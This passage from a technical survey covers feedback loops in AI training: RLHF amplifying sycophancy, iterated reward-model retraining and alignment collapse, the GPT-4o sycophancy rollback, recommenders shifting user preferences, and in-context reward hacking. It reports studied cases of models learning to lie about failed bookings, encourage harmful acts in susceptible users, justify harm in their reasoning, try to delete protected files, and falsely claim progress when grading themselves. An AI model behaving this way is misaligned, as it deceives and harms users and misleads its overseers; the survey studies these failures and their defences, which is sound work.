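Ordinary retraining weights each group's response by the group's share, while DRO here weights the two groups equally. DRO therefore strengthens the loop if the smaller group responds more than the larger one, and weakens it if the smaller group responds less.

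In Hashimoto and colleagues' setting, the data within each group stay the same and the model changes only each group's share of users. DRO works well there because its solution depends much less on these shares, and in the example with values of 1 and −1 it doesn't depend on them at all. Robustness to the mix of users therefore also keeps the system stable over time when the feedback acts by changing that mix, provided that the ball is large enough and the data are clean. It doesn't guarantee stability when the model changes how people within a group behave.

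A real service may have both kinds of loop. People whom a speech recogniser misunderstands may stop using it or change how they speak to it. A holdout could measure how strongly each group responds only if the developer can tell the groups apart, and DRO was supposed to make that unnecessary.

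## Preference training that amplifies its own errors

Chatbot developers can create a feedback loop before any user is involved, by retraining a reward model on outputs from the policy it helped train. Even without this loop, one round of training against a fixed reward model can turn a slight bias in raters' choices into a strong tendency in the policy.

### Amplification in one round

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when the belief is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the conditions under which RLHF increases it. They consider prompts that state or imply something false. Let A be 1 if a response endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The KL-optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy. The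 rate of agreement therefore changes by

Cov_ref(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

Agreement rises exactly when this covariance is positive, meaning that agreeing responses have a higher average exp(r/β) than correcting ones. For large β, the change in agreement is approximately Cov_ref(A, r)/β, so its sign depends only on which group has the higher mean reward.

Suppose the reference policy agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and every agreeing response scores 1. The table gives the rate of agreement after optimisation under two sets of scores for the corrections.

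| β | All corrections score 0 | One correction in ten scores 3, the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 41% | 34% |
| 1 | 54% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 7% |

In the right-hand column, agreeing responses have the higher mean reward (1 against 0.3), so mild optimisation increases agreement. Stronger optimisation reduces it, because the policy then produces mostly the few excellent corrections. Conversely, strong optimisation can make a policy sycophantic even if the reward model favours corrections on average, when a few agreeing responses have extremely high scores.

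Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect, but it depends on a response's rank, not its exact score. With the scores in the left-hand column, it returns an agreeing response unless all n draws are corrections, so agreement reaches 76% with only four draws.

Shapira and colleagues note that the change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the reference rate of agreement, and conclude that a model that almost always corrects the user is effectively safe from amplification. This conclusion holds only if the reward gap is small compared with β. With a gap of one point and β = 0.25, agreement would rise from 1% to 36%.

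### How raters' bias enters the reward

Optimisation can amplify a preference for agreement only if the reward already contains it. Shapira and colleagues trace this preference to people's comparisons between a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes, and the reward model fits their choices perfectly, the difference in mean reward between the two kinds of response equals the average log-odds that people prefer the agreeing one.

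For example, if raters choose agreement in 60% of such comparisons, the gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. The optimal policy then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^(1/β). Starting from 30%, agreement rises to 39% at β = 1 and to 96% at β = 0.1. The reward model has copied the raters' choices exactly, so optimisation alone accounts for the difference between the raters' 60% preference and the policy's 96% agreement.

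Neither how often raters prefer agreement nor its mean reward reliably predicts whether optimisation will increase it. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses each have a 60% chance of being preferred to a correction, while the other 10% are dangerously wrong and have only a 1% chance. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09), so agreeing responses have a lower mean reward than corrections. At β = 1, optimisation would still raise the share of agreeing responses from 30% to 37%, because it favours the more popular 90%. In this example, the mean reward predicts the right direction only when β is above about 10.

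Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder or more supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that shared misconceptions have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. If so, independent raters would be a partial remedy.

Working conditions could introduce other shared biases. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress may change what raters reward, for instance by making immediate emotional validation more appealing. If raters chose the more validating answer 50% of the time normally and 70% of the time under strain, and gave a third of their labels under strain, they would choose it about 57% of the time overall, and collecting more labels would not correct the bias. Agreement between raters wouldn't reveal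 the problem if they all worked under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the stress effect as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it, and do not claim that it explains any existing model's behaviour.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing as little else as possible. Among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference policy does, they find the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy. Developers can obtain it by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every agreeing response:

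penalty = β · log(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative

Here m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(r/β) among agreeing and correcting responses. In the left-hand column of the table, the penalty is one point at every β. In the right-hand column, it is 0.40 at β = 2 and zero in the two rows below, where training already reduces agreement. The penalty leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged, so the policy still learns which corrections are better. But it does not reduce the sycophancy already present in the reference policy.

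Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the paper also derives a single penalty that keeps average agreement at the reference level. Both versions need a detector of agreement, which is another learned score that optimisation can exploit. The developer also has to know which users are wrong, because penalising agreement with everyone would teach the policy to contradict users who are right. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-n, but they did not train a policy with their own correction.

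Their experiments test the diagnosis instead. They took factual questions with a misleading hint from the user, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored the responses with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Best-of-n selection increased agreement on these prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

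The researchers instructed a model to agree or to correct, and its natural responses may score differently, so the 30–40% figure doesn't estimate how often a chatbot would be sycophantic. The experiments also started from finished reward models, so they don't show that raters' bias caused the gaps. The theory assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any scoring function and a policy that reaches the exact optimum.

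### Retraining on the current policy's outputs

New comparisons can correct many of the errors that a fixed reward model leaves in place. After optimisation at β = 0.5 in the four-response example, nearly half of the new pairs would compare the polished wrong answer with another response, up from about one in fifty. If raters recognise the mistake, the next reward model will learn to score that answer lower.

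Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested iterated RLHF over four rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the current 410-million-parameter policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model and optimised a policy against it. Most of the results cover eight random seeds.

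Retraining helped considerably. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original fine-tuned model kept positive gold scores even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and slight over-optimisation remained with every method after the fourth.

The first round may have been unusually easy to improve on because it used only 1,000 comparisons, fewer than Gao and colleagues' proxies needed to do much better than chance.

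The result also depended on how the researchers carried information from one round to the next:

- **Preference data.** Training on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked best. A mixed sample from all rounds, no larger than one round's data, did only slightly better than the latest round alone, so the main benefit of pooling seems to be the larger amount of data. Its cost is that each reward model takes longer to train than the last.
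- **Reward models.** Averaging the scores or the weights of successive reward models did no better than using the latest one. With 160-million-parameter reward models, taking the mean or the minimum of the scores came close to pooling the data.
- **Starting policy.** Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Starting partway between the last round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement, but did not rescue the runs that had over-optimised badly.

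Restarting discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds and limits how far it can improve, but it also prevents a bias in the labels from compounding. Suppose raters keep choosing agreement 60% of the time and β is 1. A policy that restarts from 30% agreement reaches 39% in every round. If each round instead starts from the previous round's policy, with the KL penalty measured against that policy, agreement reaches 68% after four rounds. Wolf and colleagues couldn't observe this effect because their gold model defined what counted as correct.

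### A policy that influences its own reward model

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, they describe retraining as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy, with parameters θ, is the leader. The reward model is the follower, and φ*(θ) are the parameters that best fit the labels on the policy's outputs. If J is the training objective, the policy's result after the reward model has responded is F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)). By the chain rule,

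dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

Ordinary RLHF uses only the first term, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second, the *steering term*, is the effect that changing the policy has on its later scores through the data it generates.

An invented example shows why leaving it out can matter. Suppose an answer of y hundred words has a true value of 4y − y², which peaks at 4 for a 200-word answer. The reward model can only learn a reward of w per hundred words, so it cannot represent the peak. Fitting it to correct scores for the policy's latest answers gives w = 4 − y. The policy then moves to the length that maximises wy − 0.05y², where the last term stands in for the KL penalty.

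If the updates are small enough to avoid overshooting, the process settles at 364 words, where the true value is only 1.3. The reward model scores answers of that length correctly, but it still rewards extra words when they would make the answers worse. Retraining on more 364-word answers would never reveal this mistake, so the result is performatively stable.

With the steering term, training accounts for the fall in w as answers get longer. After the reward model is refitted, an answer's score wy equals its true value, 4y − y². The policy therefore settles at 190 words, with a true value of 3.99. More generally, if developers fit a reward model to correct scores by ordinary least squares with a constant term, its errors average zero over its training data. If those data come from the policy, the policy's average score after refitting equals its average true value.

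Gauthier and colleagues call the failure of ordinary retraining *alignment collapse*. They compare it to model collapse, but here the policy actively exploits the reward model's errors. They prove that an idealised policy trained against a linear reward model settles at a suboptimal point, much as in the example. They also describe a second route. Retraining corrects the exploited error, but the policy has already moved on to other responses that the reward model scores inaccurately, so the loop produces new errors instead of reinforcing old ones.

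### Foresighted policy optimisation

Their remedy, *foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO), adds the steering term back. Computing it exactly requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter of the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues simplify it by leaving out the matrix and counting only how training on a response would change that response's own score. For a reward model trained on numerical scores, the correction is

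−(r − u) · s

where r is the current score, u is the true value and s measures how strongly training on the response changes its score. Overrated responses lose reward and underrated ones gain it. In the four-response example, with s = 1 and a weight of 0.5 on the correction, the polished wrong answer falls from 5 to 2.5, while the concise correct answer rises from 3.5 to 3.75 and takes first place.

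The obvious difficulty is that this formula requires an *oracle*, a source of true values, and a developer who had one could train on it directly. The oracle-free version estimates the correction from the change in a response's score between two successive reward models:

correction ≈ latest score − previous score

One step of training on a response changes its score approximately in proportion to −(r − u) · s. A falling score therefore suggests that the response was overrated, and the method lowers it further in anticipation. If a score has just fallen from 5 to 4.6 and the weight is 5, the method subtracts another 5 × 0.4 = 2 points. For preference comparisons, the method applies the same idea to the difference between two responses' scores.

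This works only if the latest training data were informative about the response being scored. If they included nothing similar, its score may barely change, so the correction will be close to zero even if the response is badly overrated. The method can therefore miss scoring errors on the least familiar responses, where a reward model is most likely to be wrong.

Foresight also rewards a policy for its effect on later training data, which is the kind of incentive that context swapping and Bengio and colleagues' predictor are meant to remove. The incentive is useful if labels expose mistakes, but if a response will fool the raters, the correction treats it as underrated and raises its reward.

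### The language-model test

Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 rounds with one prompt each. In each round, the policy wrote eight short responses, and the researchers trained it to imitate the one with the highest score. They also updated the last layer of a small reward model, using preferences from a frozen Llama-3.2-1B model. Qwen3.5-9B then compared the trained policies' answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.

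| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with oracle against ordinary RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| FPO without oracle against ordinary RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |
| FPO with oracle against FPO without | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.78% |

Developers could use only the version without an oracle, and its advantage is small. It won 41 more questions than it lost, or 5% of the total, and the judge rated 374 as ties. The p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each policy also came from a single training run, so the test doesn't account for differences between runs.

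A simpler possible explanation for the larger gain is that the correction mainly kept the policy close to ordinary Llama output, as a KL penalty would. The oracle version used the frozen model's preferences for all eight candidates in every round, while ordinary RLHF received a label only for the candidate it selected. Those preferences depended on the probability the frozen model assigned to each response. A comparison with the untrained model would help to test this explanation, but the reported results don't include one.

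The AI judge's instructions to punish confident false statements may also have favoured caution. Some of the oracle version's answers were unhelpfully cautious. When asked to complete the name of a Gulf state, "the United what?", it replied that it had no information about such a country, while the other two policies correctly named the United Arab Emirates. All three scored about 49% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, so FPO caused no visible drop in performance there.

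The experiment shows that ordinary RLHF lost more comparisons than it won, but not that it collapsed. The evidence for collapse comes from artificial tasks where the true value is known. In one, a policy searched a ten-dimensional space using a reward network with two hidden layers of 32 units. Ordinary retraining approached the best point and then drifted away, while FPO with access to the true values reached it. But when the researchers widened the layers to 256 units, ordinary retraining largely stopped collapsing. Keeping all past training data also brought it close to the best point, although enlarging the store of recent examples from 1 to 500 did not reliably help.

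The theory assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, which gives it a single best fit. The assumption failed at all 81 points where Gauthier and colleagues checked it in the ten-dimensional task. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one with the inverted matrix, so the approximation may work even where the proof doesn't apply.

### When retraining helps

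The two studies of retraining conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by pooling all past comparisons, training a new reward model each round and restarting the policy from a trusted one. They also did better with larger reward models. Gauthier and colleagues found collapse with a small reward model, limited past data and a policy that continued from one round to the next. The collapse largely disappeared when they enlarged the reward model or kept all the data.

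The most plausible explanation for the differing results is that retraining helps when the reward model can represent the correction and has enough old and new data to learn it, and when the policy hasn't drifted too far to recover. One experiment could test this by varying the reward model's size, the data it keeps and the policy's starting point. It should also include FPO, because a developer might get the same benefit as FPO more easily by using a larger reward model or keeping old data.

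Such an experiment would also need flawed labels. Both studies treated their labelling model as correct, while Shapira and colleagues' analysis concerns cases where raters prefer the wrong answer. In those cases, more capacity and data would help the reward model learn the raters' mistake more accurately. Developers could test for this by adding a known preference for agreement to some labels and measuring sycophancy after each round against facts the raters did not supply.

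## Loops that run through users and an agent's own outputs

Feedback loops can also form when nobody retrains a reward model on labelled comparisons. If developers train a chatbot directly on users' reactions, it can gain reward by flattering users or changing what they want. Even a model with fixed weights can create a loop if it receives the results of its actions as input and tries again.

### Training on users' reactions

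Developers get users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for free, and the ratings come from the people the chatbot is meant to serve. But a user's messages can reveal what that user will reward, whereas a policy usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from users simulated by other language models. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which learns from individual good and bad ratings instead of comparisons. In each round they collected reactions to the latest policy and trained on them. The policy learned a different harmful behaviour in each of four settings:

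- **Therapy.** Users wanted support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs, and the policy learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and the policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience at first and gave higher ratings, so the policy learned to leave out the risks.
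- **Politics.** The policy learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

The original model had gone through safety training and behaved well in nearly all these situations, but the harmful behaviours appeared within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed them too.

In real therapy-like conversations, many people would reward honest advice. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with simulated users of whom only some rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% did, the policy learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. The users' descriptions hinted at whether they were gullible or independent, but the result also held without an explicit hint.

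The formula for the KL-optimal policy suggests why so few users are enough. It gives a separate solution for each prompt, which doesn't depend on how common the prompt is. Having few susceptible users may slow learning, but it doesn't change which response training favours for them. A policy that had to treat all users alike would gain from the harmful answer only if the answer's advantage with the susceptible 2% were more than 49 times its disadvantage with the rest.

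Averages can hide such behaviour. If harmful encouragement rose from 0% to 80% among 2% of users, the overall rate would rise by only 1.6 percentage points. In standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the trained models often scored no worse than the original, even when every training user was susceptible. When only 2% were susceptible, the trained models scored the same as the original.

One of the two remedies the researchers tried was adding public safety data to every round. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when the safety data made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have been falsely reassured.

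The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions was consistently best. In the booking setting, the filtered policy stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge recognised most harmful answers, but the policy still learned to produce them from the borderline cases that passed the filter.

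Reading the model's reasoning might not expose the problem either. When the researchers asked a trained model to reason before answering, it nearly always justified harmful answers as good for the user.

Williams and colleagues simulated all the users and acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic. Their experiments therefore show what a model can learn from training on such ratings, but not how many real users would give them.

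### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

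Changes that are harmless alone can combine in this way. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal scores agreement with a mistaken user at −1 and user ratings score it at +1.5, while both score a correction at 0. With 20% of the weight on user ratings and the rest on the main signal, agreement scores −0.5 overall. Two changes each move another 15% of the total weight to user ratings. Either change alone raises the score for agreement to −0.125, which is still below the 0 for a correction. Both together raise it to +0.25, and optimisation then increases agreement, as the covariance condition in the previous section implies.

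OpenAI's tests on fixed datasets generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions of a model on different groups of users, the small number who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no pre-release test measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user signals and later called this the wrong decision.

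The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that the update had used for training. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on the test whether or not its answers had improved. The only warning came from the testers' impressions, which did not depend on those ratings.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

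In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second account, it promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results are good. It also planned an optional "alpha" test with volunteers in some cases. Neither account includes an experiment that removes only the new ratings signal, so how much that signal contributed to the sycophancy is unknown.

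### Penalising changes in what users want

Optimising for long-term satisfaction can strengthen the incentive to change users. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of a recommender that can show Bob conspiracy content. Bob first rates the content at −100, but seeing it changes him so that he rates it at +100. A system that looks only one step ahead has no incentive to show it, while one that looks three or more steps ahead does best by always showing it.

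A short horizon can also cause harm. Clickbait raises engagement now but reduces trust later, and only a system with a longer horizon takes the loss of trust into account. Changing the horizon therefore removes some incentives to influence users and can create others.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, penalise the change in preferences directly. They first train a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then score the items that users choose by three sets of preferences: the users' current ones, their initial ones, and those they would have developed if they had seen random items. This third set is a rough substitute for natural change. The recommender maximises

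r(current) + ν₁ · r(initial) + ν₂ · r(natural)

where ν₁ and ν₂ are weights chosen by the developer. An item that appeals to a user only because the recommender has changed the user's tastes scores well on the first term and badly on the other two.

The table shows total scores in a simulation with equal weights.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
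|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Long-term optimisation without a penalty produced the most engagement, but users ended up choosing items they would originally have found worthless. The penalty prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalised recommender scored highest on the sum, which is unsurprising because it was trained on that quantity.

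These recommenders trained on the simulator's true users, which a real company couldn't do safely. When the researchers trained them on their learned model of users instead, the penalised recommender still scored 15.52 with the true users. The unpenalised recommender scored 7.17 under the learned model, more than twice its true score of 3.36. So the learned model is also a proxy that optimisation can exploit, although it still ranked the two recommenders correctly.

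The researchers also assumed a known rule for how users choose items and designed the simulation to reward manipulation. They did not test the penalty on real users.

### Which changes are legitimate

A penalty on every change in a user's preferences would also discourage a language tutor from making a student more interested in reading. Developers therefore have to decide whose judgement of a change counts: the student's before the lessons, the student's afterwards, or someone else's. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight possible answers and find problems with all of them.

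| Objective | Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Rewards making users easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Ignores the user's earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Can prevent a legitimate change of mind |
| Natural shifts | Those the user would have had without the system | Rules out improving on natural change, and still allows some harmful influence |
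| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, if they develop as they would without the system | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The user's now, for the next step only | Still rewards clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to know which set is correct |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the user could come to have | May permit only inaction |

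Unambiguous desirability resembles the robust methods for a fixed reward. A policy qualifies only if it does at least as well as inaction under every set of preferences the user could come to have. In Bob's case, his original preferences rule out showing him conspiracy content, and the preferences he could acquire count against withholding it, so only inaction qualifies.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical structure can describe both harmful and welcome influence. If Bob disliked vegetables and came to enjoy them, the numbers could be identical to those for a harmful change, but many people would approve. The designer has to make a moral judgement that neither the formula nor more data about users would supply.

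### In-context reward hacking

A language-model *agent* uses tools to act, reads the results and decides what to do next. It can optimise this way without any change to its weights. *In-context reward hacking* occurs when repeated attempts improve the agent's performance on its stated goal but make its behaviour less safe. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two mechanisms for this, following work by Pan and colleagues in 2024.

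In *output refinement*, the agent revises a piece of work in response to feedback. Pan and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets also became more toxic. In *policy refinement*, the agent changes how it pursues the task. One GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to complete its task.

Output refinement can cause harm without the agent aiming for it. Suppose an agent repeatedly varies a tweet and keeps whichever version gets more engagement. If each variation changes engagement by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation 1, engagement rises by 0.40 per round on average. If changes in engagement and toxicity have a correlation of 0.3, toxicity rises on average by 0.12 of its own standard deviation per round, or 1.2 after ten rounds.

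Wan and colleagues reran the tweet experiment on four models and tested them on tool-use tasks in a simulated environment. They compared unprotected agents with agents told to put safety before the task and agents using their own method, LLM-based constraint optimisation (LCO). In LCO, the model first lists safety constraints for the task. It then produces several candidate actions, combines or alters them, and selects one that balances safety and effectiveness.

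| Model | Toxicity rose: unprotected | Toxicity rose: safety first | Toxicity rose: LCO | Unsafe tool use: unprotected | Unsafe tool use: safety first | Unsafe tool use: LCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 42% | 46% | 32% | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 70% | 37% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69% | 35% | 43% | 22% | 17% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85% | 70% | 53% | 33% | 15% | 6% |

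If toxicity had no trend, it would still rise in about half the runs by chance, so the 53% for Llama with LCO is close to no effect, while 85% is a strong effect. The Llama percentages match counts out of 19 or 20 runs, and with so few runs, chance could explain a difference of ten percentage points.

A more capable model was not reliably safer. Tweet toxicity rose more often with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, although GPT-4 used tools unsafely less often. Telling the agents to put safety first reduced both problems in every model, but toxicity still rose in 70% of runs with GPT-4 and Llama.

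LCO had the lowest or joint-lowest rate of unsafe tool use in every model, but the simple instruction did better on toxicity with GPT-3.5 and Qwen. Much of LCO's benefit may come from listing the constraints, the step that needs the least computation. With GPT-4, this step alone reduced the share of runs with rising toxicity from 76% to 42%, close to the full method's 37%. LCO also uses a toxicity classifier to assess candidate tweets, so low measured toxicity is partly built into the method. GPT-3.5 estimated engagement, so no real audience took part.

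### Agents that grade their own progress

An agent may also decide for itself whether its last change was an improvement. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes an agent that edited a website's landing page and sign-up steps to attract more sign-ups from simulated users. Each run had six rounds. If the evaluator accepted a change, the change went live. Otherwise, the website returned to its last accepted version.

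Park and Choi compared three evaluators, with three runs each. The first accepted any change the agent reported as an improvement. The second was a stronger language model that read the agent's summary, the files and the exact changes, and was told to reject unsupported claims. The third was an external check that accepted a change only if sign-ups rose. The researchers isolated the sign-up data so the agent could not read or alter it.

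| Evaluator | Accepted changes that didn't help | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| External check | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The website started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, so its reports didn't show which changes worked. In one run that relied on these reports, three useful changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104, then three plausible additions, such as a customer testimonial, lowered them to 91.

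The stronger model's rates mean it accepted four of ten harmful changes and rejected three of eight useful ones. Its arguments were often sensible, but nothing it could read showed how these simulated users would respond. In a second task, where it could check every requirement by reading the files, it made no such mistakes. A better judge of text can therefore be enough when the text contains the information needed for the decision.

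The external check's rule guarantees both its 0% and that sign-ups never fell. The higher level it reached is a measured result, but with three runs per evaluator, Park and Choi do not claim that this ranking is stable. The external check did almost as well (110.0) when the agent learned only whether a change had been accepted, without seeing the sign-up figures. The main benefit therefore seems to come from keeping bad changes off the website.

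A check on a real website would be less exact, because the simulation removed the usual noise from comparisons by reusing the same random numbers within each run. If a change reduced average daily sign-ups from 100 to 95 and a developer compared the day before it with the day after, random variation would make the change look like an improvement about 35% of the time.

The sign-up count was also a proxy. When the agent removed email verification, the external check counted the extra sign-ups as progress, while the stronger model flagged them as unverified. An external measure can correct an agent's false reports, but the agent then exploits whatever that measure leaves out.

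### Tested and recommended safeguards

OpenAI's A/B test failed partly because its measures were not independent of the training signal. Williams and colleagues' standard tests were independent of the training ratings but still missed harm confined to a few users. Checking a random sample of real conversations would also help. If 2% of users are susceptible and the chatbot gives half of them harmful answers, a sample of 300 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one such answer. Somebody still has to recognise the answer as harmful, which is harder when a chatbot subtly discourages a booking than when it lies about one.

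Park and Choi's experiment gives direct but small-scale evidence for combining an external check with rollback. In an early version of their setup, rejected changes stayed on the website, and the choice of evaluator made no clear difference to the final result. A check that only records a problem may therefore do little to prevent it.

A limit on the number of rounds is so far only a recommendation. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, include budgets for time, money and computation among an agent's basic components, but neither Park and Choi nor Wan and colleagues tested a limit. In the invented tweet example, stopping after three rounds instead of ten would reduce the added toxicity by 70%, but it would also reduce the added engagement. A limit works better when the useful changes come first, as in the run that peaked at 104. But a developer would need the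 sign-up data to know to stop after the third round, and could use those data to reject the bad changes directly.

Qi and colleagues also recommend making release depend on tests suited to the intended use. The GPT-4o case shows that releasing a model to a few users first is not enough if the developer measures only whether they like it. OpenAI's planned alpha test could produce more detailed comments, but the volunteers may not include the users most at risk. OpenAI does not report trying the alpha test in either of its accounts.

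OpenAI's rollback shows that a company can withdraw a faulty model within days of noticing the problem. But restoring an earlier model does not undo what users have already done on the faulty model's advice, or any change in what they want. To limit those harms, the developer has to detect the problem before release or while few people are using the model.

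## Evidence from systems in use

Nearly all the results so far come from small models, and comparisons between methods usually relied on a gold model or an AI judge. Companies train much larger models, often against programmed tests as well as learned rewards, and publish only part of what they do. There is therefore less evidence from deployed systems, and little of it tests a particular defence.

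### What a gold model can miss

A gold model is useful only if it gives low scores to the mistakes that the proxy overrates. Researchers often train the proxy on the gold model's labels, and sometimes build both from the same language model, so the two can easily share a bias.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. This gold model agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to imitate its choices and then served as judges while other Qwen3 models learned to write stories. Some judges gave a verdict at once and others reasoned first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on existing stories, but in seven of eight settings, training with the direct judges produced story-writing models with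 higher peak ratings from the gold model. One reasoning judge produced a better story-writing model when used at an earlier stage of its training, when its accuracy was 79.2%, than at the end, when its accuracy was 82.3%.

The gold model also gave direct verdicts, so the direct judges may have done well partly because they shared its preferences. To check, the researchers had a larger Qwen3 model compare stories from the highest-rated versions of the policies in two settings. It preferred the direct judges' policies in 42 of 80 comparisons, about what one would expect if there were no difference. High gold ratings also coincided with an obvious fault in one setting, where 94% of the stories from a policy's top-rated version had the same opening line.

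Peak scores can also mislead. With one reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the peak version would beat the final one in about 85% of comparisons. A policy whose judge had no special training finished at 542, so training the judge looks worthwhile at the peak but slightly harmful by the end.

The regret method's lead was likewise measured at the peak, and Max-Min's clearest advantage was on the worst-case score it had trained on.

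Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) made a stronger check in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They averaged the scores of two gold models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, and compared the result with judgements by models from other families. Two Gemma 4 judges agreed with the gold reward on about 86% of test pairs, and Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed on 87% of the pairs it decided.

The researchers then measured how much of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward:

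unsupported share = 1 − (gold gain / proxy gain)

Both gains are in standard deviations. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the unsupported share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the policy and the proxy. The gold reward levelled off and fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the penalty.

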